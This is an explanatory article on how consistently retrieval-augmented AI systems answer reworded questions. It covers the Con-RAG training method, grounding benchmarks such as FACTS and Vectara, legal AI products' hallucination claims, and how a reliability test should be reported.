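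This is compatible with the greater stability that Qin and colleagues found when prompts included examples, because an example can show a model what form its answer should take without showing it which sentence of a new document to use.

Step-by-step reasoning lowered consistency in 10 of the 11 comparisons, by 2.0 to 8.6 points. Each drop is within the margin of error for about 100 questions, but so many drops are unlikely to be chance. Part of the reason may be that longer outputs have more near-ties. The judge may also have marked some pairs as inconsistent because the reasoning differed, even though the final answers matched. On HotpotQA, Llama's exact match fell from 37% to 31%, but the share of answers that contained the reference answer stayed at 42%, so the answers had become wordier.

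Reasoning still helped with some questions that require combining facts. On MuSiQue, it raised the share of Llama's answers that contained the reference answer from 12% to 19%. An operator may reasonably accept slightly less consistent answers in return, but should measure the loss of consistency by comparing only the final answers. These models were instructed to reason, and newer models that learned to reason in training may behave differently.

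### Training on agreement between paraphrases

The method that the Capital One and Maryland researchers propose, Con-RAG, trains the generator by reinforcement learning. It rewards an answer for resembling the answers to other wordings of the question. For each training question, it works as follows:

1. A larger model writes six paraphrases, and the retriever fetches documents for each one.
2. The generator samples four answers to each paraphrase, which gives 24 answers.
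3. Each answer receives a reward equal to its average similarity to the answers given to the other paraphrases.
4. The method compares each reward with the average for the same paraphrase, which gives the answer's advantage.
5. An update makes the tokens of answers with a positive advantage more probable and those of answers with a negative advantage less probable. A limit on the size of each step keeps the model from changing too abruptly.

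With $n$ paraphrases and $g$ answers to each, the reward for answer $o_{ij}$, the $j$-th answer to paraphrase $i$, is

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{(n-1)g} \sum_{u \neq i} \sum_{m=1}^{g} \text{sim}(o_{ij}, o_{um})$$

and its advantage is $(r_{ij} - \mu_i)/\sigma_i$, where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for paraphrase $i$. The similarity is BLEU-1 for short answers. For long ones it is BLEU-2, which also counts matching pairs of words.

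A scaled-down example of the reward uses three wordings of the projector question and two answers to each. Identical answers have a BLEU-1 similarity of 1, while "Seven days" and "Two days" have a similarity of 0.5 because they share one of their two words.

| Wording | Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seven days | 0.875 | +1 |
| 1 | Two days | 0.625 | −1 |
| 2 | Seven days | 0.75 | 0 |
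| 2 | Seven days | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | Seven days | 0.875 | +1 |
| 3 | Two days | 0.625 | −1 |

The first answer is compared with the four answers to wordings 2 and 3, so its reward is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. The update makes "Seven days" more likely under wordings 1 and 3. Wording 2 contributes nothing because its two answers earned the same reward. The calculation doesn't use the notice or a correct answer, so it would have reinforced "Fourteen days" if most of the samples had given that answer.

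Comparing every answer with all the answers to the other paraphrases takes 24 × 20 = 480 comparisons per question. Con-RAG reduces this to 72 by picking three other paraphrases at random for each answer and comparing it with one answer to each. A small sample can be misleading. For example, "Two days" would get the full reward if it were compared only with other answers of "Two days". But the estimate is right on average, so such errors should largely cancel out over many updates.

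Even a single comparison per answer raised consistency on Natural Questions from 68.2% to 70.8%. The standard setting reached 75.5%, and the largest sample reached 76.2%. Training requires no reference answers, but it needs substantial hardware. The researchers updated all of the model's weights on eight A100 graphics processors.

For the four short-answer datasets, the researchers did use reference answers and added an accuracy reward of equal weight. They also compared Con-RAG with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce a reference answer for every paraphrase. The next table gives Llama's results. Accuracy is measured by exact match for the first four datasets and by an LLM judge for the last two.

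| Dataset | Consistency, untrained | Consistency, fine-tuned | Consistency, Con-RAG | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Con-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 88.5 | 81.2 | 93.0 | 56.0 | 24.0 | 77.0 |
| HotpotQA | 71.9 | 78.5 | 88.2 | 37.0 | 39.7 | 45.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 76.4 | 83.3 | 95.5 | 28.0 | 33.0 | 39.0 |
| MuSiQue | 69.7 | 79.8 | 92.7 | 8.0 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
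| ELI5 | 74.2 | 41.7 | 80.8 | 74.0 | 51.0 | 78.0 |
| Natural Questions | 68.2 | 55.0 | 75.5 | 61.0 | 22.0 | 59.0 |

Con-RAG made the answers more consistent on all six datasets, and on all five that the researchers used for Qwen. That is good evidence that it works, but the size of each gain is uncertain because each dataset had only about 100 questions. Much of the disagreement on long answers remained. On Natural Questions, training reduced the share of disagreeing pairs from 31.8% to 24.5%, leaving more than three-quarters of the disagreement.

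Some of the gains in accuracy come from the form of the answers. On TriviaQA, exact match rose by 21 points, but the share of answers that contained the reference answer rose by only nine, from 74% to 83%. Training apparently also taught the model to give the answer without extra words, which raises the exact match score.

Supervised fine-tuning did badly on long answers. It penalises any departure from the reference text, even when the meaning is the same, so the model learns to imitate the style of the references. Two earlier methods that use reference answers to train for consistency, Chain of Guidance and Consistency Alignment Training, also left Llama less consistent on both long-answer datasets than it was without training. The fine-tuned model's fall from 56% to 24% on TriviaQA is harder to explain, because those questions have short, clear answers. This baseline may have been poorly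 tuned, in which case the comparison overstates Con-RAG's advantage.

Because an operator's questions will differ from the training questions, the researchers also trained Llama on one long-answer dataset and tested it on the other. Training on Natural Questions raised consistency on ELI5 from 74.2% to 77.6% and left accuracy at 74%. Training on ELI5 raised consistency on Natural Questions from 68.2% to 72.1%, but accuracy fell from 61% to 57%. About half the consistency gain carried over in each case. Both datasets contain general questions that the system answers from Wikipedia, so questions about a company's policies or a hospital's guidelines would be a harder test.

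### Answers that become consistently wrong

The main objection to this training is that it rewards agreement whether or not the answer is right. A model could earn the full reward by giving the same wrong answer to every wording, or a reply so generic that it fits any question. The Capital One and Maryland researchers accept that Con-RAG can produce answers that are consistent but wrong, but they argue that these are better than answers that are wrong and inconsistent, because they are more predictable. They also expect such answers to be uncommon, because a correct answer is more likely than an invented one to recur across different wordings and documents.

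To guard against collapse into generic answers, they use a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty for the long-answer datasets. The penalty grows as the trained model's probabilities move away from those of the original model, so a reply that the original model would rarely have given becomes costly. Its weight is 0.05 for long answers and zero for short ones, where the accuracy reward does the same job. The researchers advise choosing the weight by judged accuracy on held-out questions, because the training reward alone always favours a weaker penalty. They list these signs of collapse, and recommend raising the weight if any of them appears:

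- word overlap between answers rises while judged consistency or accuracy falls
- answers get shorter or use less varied wording
- the distance from the original model grows rapidly

The model did not collapse into giving every question the same empty reply, since it kept a judged accuracy of 59% on Natural Questions and reached 78% on ELI5. But it isn't clear how much the penalty contributed, because the researchers report no long-answer run without it and no comparison of different penalty weights. The penalty also pulls the model towards its original behaviour, so it offers no protection if the original model was already wrong.

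Milder forms of the problem are harder to exclude. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen on TriviaQA with the consistency reward alone and no penalty. They point out that exact match rose from 42.0% to 51.5%. However, the share of answers that contained the reference answer barely moved, from 58.0% to 59.0%. With fixed documents, BLEU agreement rose by 20 points, but judged consistency rose by only half a point. The answers became much more alike in wording, but hardly more alike in meaning or more often correct. For long answers, the researchers limited training samples to 64 tokens, which may have encouraged short replies that have less room to differ. They name shrinking answers as a warning sign but don't report answer lengths.

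Steady average accuracy doesn't resolve the objection either. Suppose a system answers each of ten questions correctly under three of five wordings, so its accuracy is 60%. After training, it answers six of the questions correctly under every wording and four wrongly under every wording. Accuracy is still 60% and consistency is perfect, but rewording those four questions no longer produces a right answer. To detect this, a tester has to count how many questions are answered wrongly under every wording, both before and after training. The published averages don't include that count.

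Disagreement between answers is also a useful warning. A user who asks twice and gets different answers knows to check the document, and Sun and colleagues use the instability of wrong answers to filter them out. Training that makes wrong answers stable would weaken both safeguards. Consistent errors are therefore better than inconsistent ones only where predictability matters more than finding the errors.

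It is also unclear whether the trained model's answers are faithful to the documents. During training, each paraphrase comes with its own documents, and the model receives a higher reward when its answers agree even though the documents differ. It can achieve this by finding the facts that the documents share, or by ignoring the documents and answering from memory. The researchers measured accuracy and consistency, which cannot distinguish these strategies when the remembered answer is correct. An operator can check by changing a fact in the documents, for instance from seven days to five. The trained model should then answer "five days" at least as often as the original model does.

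### Choosing another model

Switching models may be the only option for an operator who uses a commercial service. Larger or newer models did better in experiments by Qin and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Yu and colleagues, but none of these groups reworded neutral questions while keeping the documents fixed.

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026) studied adaptive systems, in which the model decides whether to search and what to search for. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with QwQ-32B, a larger model trained to reason, and concluded that larger models perform better but are not correspondingly more robust. When people reworded the questions, QwQ-32B changed its decision about whether to search in up to 55% of cases. Random sampling was not the main reason, because decisions on one dataset changed about as often at a temperature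 of 0 (44.6%) as at 0.7 (45.5%).

Whether the larger model, QwQ, was less robust than Llama depends partly on how one measures robustness. With one search method on 2WikiMultiHopQA, spelling errors reduced Llama's accuracy from 20.2% to 9.8% and QwQ's from 59.2% to 45.8%. QwQ lost more percentage points (13.4 against 10.4), but it also had more correct answers to lose. It lost less than a quarter of its original score, while Llama lost about half.

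The results for answer similarity are also mixed. Jang and colleagues measured how much the answers to different versions of a question varied in meaning, with lower scores indicating less variation. With the search method above and a different retriever, the score was 0.667 for Llama and 0.465 for QwQ. With a second method, which searches when the model's token probabilities indicate uncertainty, it was 0.414 for Llama and 0.511 for QwQ. The two models come from different families and only one was trained to reason, so even a clear result could not have isolated the effect of size. The documents also changed with the wording.

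The Capital One and Maryland tests kept the documents the same, and the untrained Llama was more consistent than the smaller Qwen on four of the five datasets both were tested on. But both models are small. Different judges also scored them, so Llama's modest advantage is uncertain.

None of these studies tested paraphrased questions against fixed documents on the frontier models of late 2026. When a document states the answer clearly, these models' answers probably vary less with wording than Llama-3.1-8B's do, but how much less is unknown. An operator choosing between two current models can test both with the same paraphrase sets and saved documents, running each wording more than once, and should repeat the test when a provider updates its model.

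## What a reliability claim about grounded answers can cover

A supplier who calls a grounded system "95% reliable" could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own test:

| Claim | Test | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The documents support the answers | Compare each answer with the documents | The documents may be out of date, or the answer may omit a condition |
| The answers are correct | Compare each answer with a checked reference | The model may have answered from memory, or may fail under another wording |
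| The answers repeat on the same input | Run identical prompts several times | The same wrong answer may come back every time |
| The answers hold across wordings | Run paraphrase sets with fixed documents | Every wording may get the same wrong answer |

The multiple-choice tests by Lunardi and colleagues include an extreme case of consistency without correctness. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent across paraphrases (a correlation of 0.79), but among smaller models the correlation was negative (−0.51). This is probably partly because some weak models ignored the question and always picked the same option, which would make them perfectly consistent. Four models from three different families had identical accuracies on all six benchmarks, between 22% and 27%, as they would if they all did this.

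### What faithfulness benchmarks measure

Suppliers often support a claim about grounding with a score from a public benchmark. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of the best known, which Google maintains. People wrote its 1,719 requests, each of which comes with a single document of up to 32,000 tokens and an instruction to answer only from it. The model has to follow the document even where it conflicts with outside knowledge, so the benchmark measures whether the document supports the answer, not whether the answer is true.

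*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2, which keeps the requests but changes the LLM judges and their prompt. A response passes if it addresses the request and the input supports every claim that needs support. When the request is to summarize why revenue fell, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue" fails because it is too vague to address the request, even though the document supports it.

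Each document comes with one request, and neither paper describes any reworded versions. Many people wrote the requests in their own styles, so the score averages over different ways of writing, but it can't show whether rewording a particular request would change the result. A model that scores 70% might succeed on 70% of the documents regardless of wording, or on every document with 70% of wordings.

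Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) combines the grounding test with tests of memory, web search and images. The headline FACTS Score averages all four, so it is a poor guide to grounding. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%, but only the fourth-highest grounding score, 69.0%, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (74.2%), Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%) and GPT-5 (69.6%). The grounding scores have margins of error of about two points, which don't account for mistakes by the judges.

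Those mistakes are large. Cheng and colleagues compared the two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with human labels on 320 responses. The published precision and recall imply that people had marked 252 of these as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. It also follows that the judges made these errors:

| Judge | Ungrounded responses passed, out of 68 | Grounded responses rejected, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|
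| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 22 | 69 |

If the judges made errors at the same rates on a model whose responses were all grounded, that model would score only about 78%. A score of 69% therefore doesn't mean that 31% of the responses contained unsupported claims.

Comparisons between models are safer than absolute rates, but the judges' error rates may differ by model. Cheng and colleagues used two judges because models tend to favour their own outputs, and the four highest grounding scores did go to Gemini models and GPT-5. But favouritism towards a model family can't fully explain this, since GPT-5.1 scored 50.0% and OpenAI's o3 only 36.2%.

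Vectara, a company that sells grounded systems and tools for detecting unsupported text, runs a leaderboard with a different task. In the current version, introduced in late 2025, each model summarises more than 7,700 articles that Vectara keeps private. Every article comes with the same prompt, which tells the model to use only the article and keep the summary under 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

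This test has no user question, so only the prompt template could be paraphrased, and it never changes. The hallucination rate also leaves out articles that the model declined to summarise. Vectara publishes the answer rate alongside it, because a model could otherwise improve its result by refusing difficult articles. Vectara presents the leaderboard as a guide to choosing models for RAG, but its announcement gives no error rate for HHEM. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that current detectors have ample room for improvement on RAG benchmarks.

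The FACTS and Vectara leaderboards can rate the same model quite differently. Gemini 3 Pro ranked fourth of 15 models for grounding on FACTS, but had a hallucination rate of 13.6% on Vectara's test and was outside its top 25. These results don't contradict each other, because Vectara lists more models and the tasks and scoring differ. A supplier's hallucination rate is therefore meaningful only if the supplier also names the task, the prompt and the judge.

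Scores from a single wording may still rank models well. In Lunardi and colleagues' tests, the ranking under the original wording closely matched the ranking under paraphrases, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark. The accuracies were less dependable. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 28 of the 34 models scored higher on the original questions than in the middle half of their scores on 1,000 random mixtures of wordings. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from paraphrases that changed a question's meaning. If the pattern carries over to grounded answers, a benchmark with one wording is better evidence of which model is more accurate than of how often either model is right.

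### Average, all-wordings and worst-wording rates

A reliability claim based on several wordings can quote the average accuracy or the share of questions answered correctly under every wording, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a system answers 90 of 100 questions correctly under each of five wordings, so its average accuracy is 90%. If the same ten questions fail each time, it answers 90% correctly under all five wordings. If a different ten fail under each wording, that share drops to 50%. If failures are independent across wordings, the expected share is $0.9^5$, or about 59%.

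More generally, if $a_i$ is the accuracy under wording $i$ and there are $k$ wordings, then

$$\max\Big(0,\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (1 - a_i)\Big) \;\le\; \text{all-wordings rate} \;\le\; \min_i a_i$$

Real failures probably overlap, because some questions are harder than others. GPT-5's failures overlapped in this way in Yu and colleagues' closed-book test, so a figure between 59% and 90% is more likely than one near 50%. Determining the exact figure requires per-question results.

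The average across wordings is the right figure for an operator who wants to know how many wrong answers the system will give when each user asks once. The test should weight each wording by how often people use it. If one wording accounts for 80% of real questions, a plain average over five wordings gives it a weight of only 20%.

The all-wordings rate matters when everybody needs the right answer however they ask. A hospital that puts its dosing limits into a grounded assistant can't accept that some nurses get the wrong limit because of how they typed the question. The rate means little without the number of wordings tested. If failures were independent, testing ten wordings instead of five would lower it from 59% to 35%.

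The all-wordings rate also falls for reasons unrelated to wording. If random sampling makes a system right 90% of the time on every question, five runs of the same prompt will all be correct for only 59% of questions. The tester therefore has to compare the all-wordings rate with the share of questions answered correctly on every run when one prompt is run as many times as there are wordings. Scoring mistakes lower the rate too. If a judge independently rejects 2% of correct answers, a perfect system will appear to pass all five wordings on only 90% of questions.

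The worst-wording rate is the lowest accuracy under any single kind of wording. It is useful when some users tend to write in that way. Suppose accuracy is 95% under four kinds of wording and 70% when the question contains typing errors. The average across the five kinds is 90%, but users get only 70% accuracy on questions they mistype. The all-wordings rate, which is the share of questions answered correctly under all five kinds, is between 50% and 70%.

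Picking the lowest of several measured scores exaggerates the harm from bad wording, because chance lowers some of the scores. If five wordings all had a true accuracy of 90% and the tester scored each on a separate sample of 100 questions, the lowest score would average between 86% and 87%. A tester who finds a bad wording should test it again on new questions before publishing its score as the worst case.

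### A product claim in legal research

Legal research companies have made some of the strongest public claims about grounded answers. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for Lexis+ AI, according to *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), an article in the online legal research journal LLRX. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters later bought, said its CoCounsel tool "does not make up facts".

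In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested three such products and GPT-4 on more than 200 legal queries fixed in advance, and reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition. By that definition, Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on more than one in six queries, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research hallucinated on a third of them. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the queries accurately and Westlaw 42%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three products.

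The LexisNexis claim of "hallucination-free" covers only the linked citations. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it named a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. The citation existed, so the company kept its promise in a narrow sense, but a lawyer who took the claim to cover the whole answer would have been misled.

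Magesh and colleagues designed the queries to find vulnerabilities, so routine use may produce fewer errors. The reported rates measure whether answers are correct and supported, but not whether they stay stable when a question is reworded. Outsiders also can't hold the documents fixed in closed products, so the results don't show how much of the error came from retrieval.

Both companies disputed the findings. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had shown a lower rate. LexisNexis also used the study in its marketing, on a page titled *Stanford study finds Lexis AI provides accurate responses*, which says it does so "at more than three times the rate" of a Thomson Reuters product. Lexis's accuracy rate of 65% is only about one and a half times Westlaw's 42%, so that product must be Ask Practical Law AI, which gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries.

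The tests ended in April 2024, and the products have changed since. When LexisNexis released a second generation of its tool, it said it promised "not perfection", but that all linked citations were free of hallucinations. LexisNexis released a newer product, Protégé, in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released a Westlaw version of CoCounsel that August. LLRX cautions that the study doesn't appear to apply to these current tools. The 17% to 33% range is therefore out of date for them, but that isn't evidence that they are accurate.

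*U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals case from April 2026, suggests that an answer can still cite real sources and be wrong. A lawyer's staff had prepared a brief with CoCounsel, apparently after August 2025. The brief cited real authorities but contained false quotations and misleading arguments, and the court held the lawyer responsible for failing to check them. One brief can't show how often this happens, and LLRX's account doesn't establish which errors came from the software. The case does show why someone buying such a tool should ask whether a promise about citations also covers the quotations and the legal conclusion.

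### Official definitions

Official definitions of reliability are much broader than any of these tests. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance under a variety of circumstances. Variation in wording fits better under robustness, but only if the people specifying the system include it among the circumstances. A supplier could meet the definition of reliability even if the "given conditions" included only one approved wording.

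Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. That could plausibly include unexpected wording, but the article doesn't mention paraphrases or set a minimum score. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but the article doesn't specifically require them to report accuracy separately for different wordings.

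The article doesn't cover most question-answering assistants, because they are not high-risk systems under the Act. For those that are, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

### When different answers are acceptable

A definition of reliability should not require a model to answer every question identically each time. One FACTS request, "What are some tips on saving money?", comes with a long list of tips for college students. One answer might recommend cheaper food and another a spending plan, and both would be faithful and useful. Another request asks what a particular appeals court concluded about medical marijuana prosecutions, and every answer to it should give the same conclusion, even if the wording varies.

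*Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* accepts that different correct answers may be fine in many applications, but argues that healthcare, finance and law may need the same information every time. Whether an application needs this consistency depends on what a user loses by getting one valid answer instead of another, not just on the field. If a bank offers two ways to close an account and only one is free, a customer who hears only about the other loses money, even though the answer was correct.

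Variation is also harder to accept when it follows a pattern. Suppose answers usually mention the exception for exam weeks when people write formally but not when they write casually. Each short answer might pass as a reasonable summary, but people who write casually consistently get less information. An overall consistency score would hide this pattern, but a tester can detect it by comparing what the answers contain for each kind of wording.

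Testers can decide in advance what must stay the same. For the FACTS test on images, Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential and non-essential facts for each question. A good answer had to cover the essential facts without contradicting anything on the list. The same method would work for grounded answers. An answer to the projector question would have to include both the seven-day limit and the exam-week exception. No single money-saving tip would be essential, so only a contradiction would count as a failure there.

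The lists take time to write, and people need to write them before seeing the system's answers. Automatic scoring is also imperfect. The FACTS judge scored 72.3 for coverage and 78.2 for contradictions, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with people. Coverage, the judgment that reveals omissions, is the harder of the two.

### What to report

A reader can judge a reliability claim if the report of the test includes the following:

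- Documents: which texts the model received, their dates and order, and whether people confirmed that they contain the answers.
- Wordings: how many each question had, what kinds of change they included, and whether they came from users, people writing for the test or a language model.
- Validation: who checked that the wordings mean the same, how many they rejected, and whether leading questions were in a separate set.
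- Decoding: the model version, the prompt template, the sampling settings and whether caching was on.
- Rerun baseline: how often answers agreed, and how often they were all correct, when the wording stayed the same.
- Judge: the model and its full prompt, with its error rates in both directions against human labels.
- Uncertainty: confidence intervals that treat the question, not the individual answer, as the unit.
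- Per-question results: how many questions the system answered correctly under all wordings, some of them and none.

With invented figures, a claim based on such a test might read:

> We asked 300 questions about the equipment desk's rules of 1 October 2026 and supplied the same two documents each time. Each question had five wordings, which two people had checked. On average, 90% of the answers were correct. The system answered 71% of questions correctly under all five wordings (95% confidence interval: 66% to 76%). When we ran a single wording five times, it answered 80% of questions correctly in all five runs. We have not tested leading questions or later versions of the rules.
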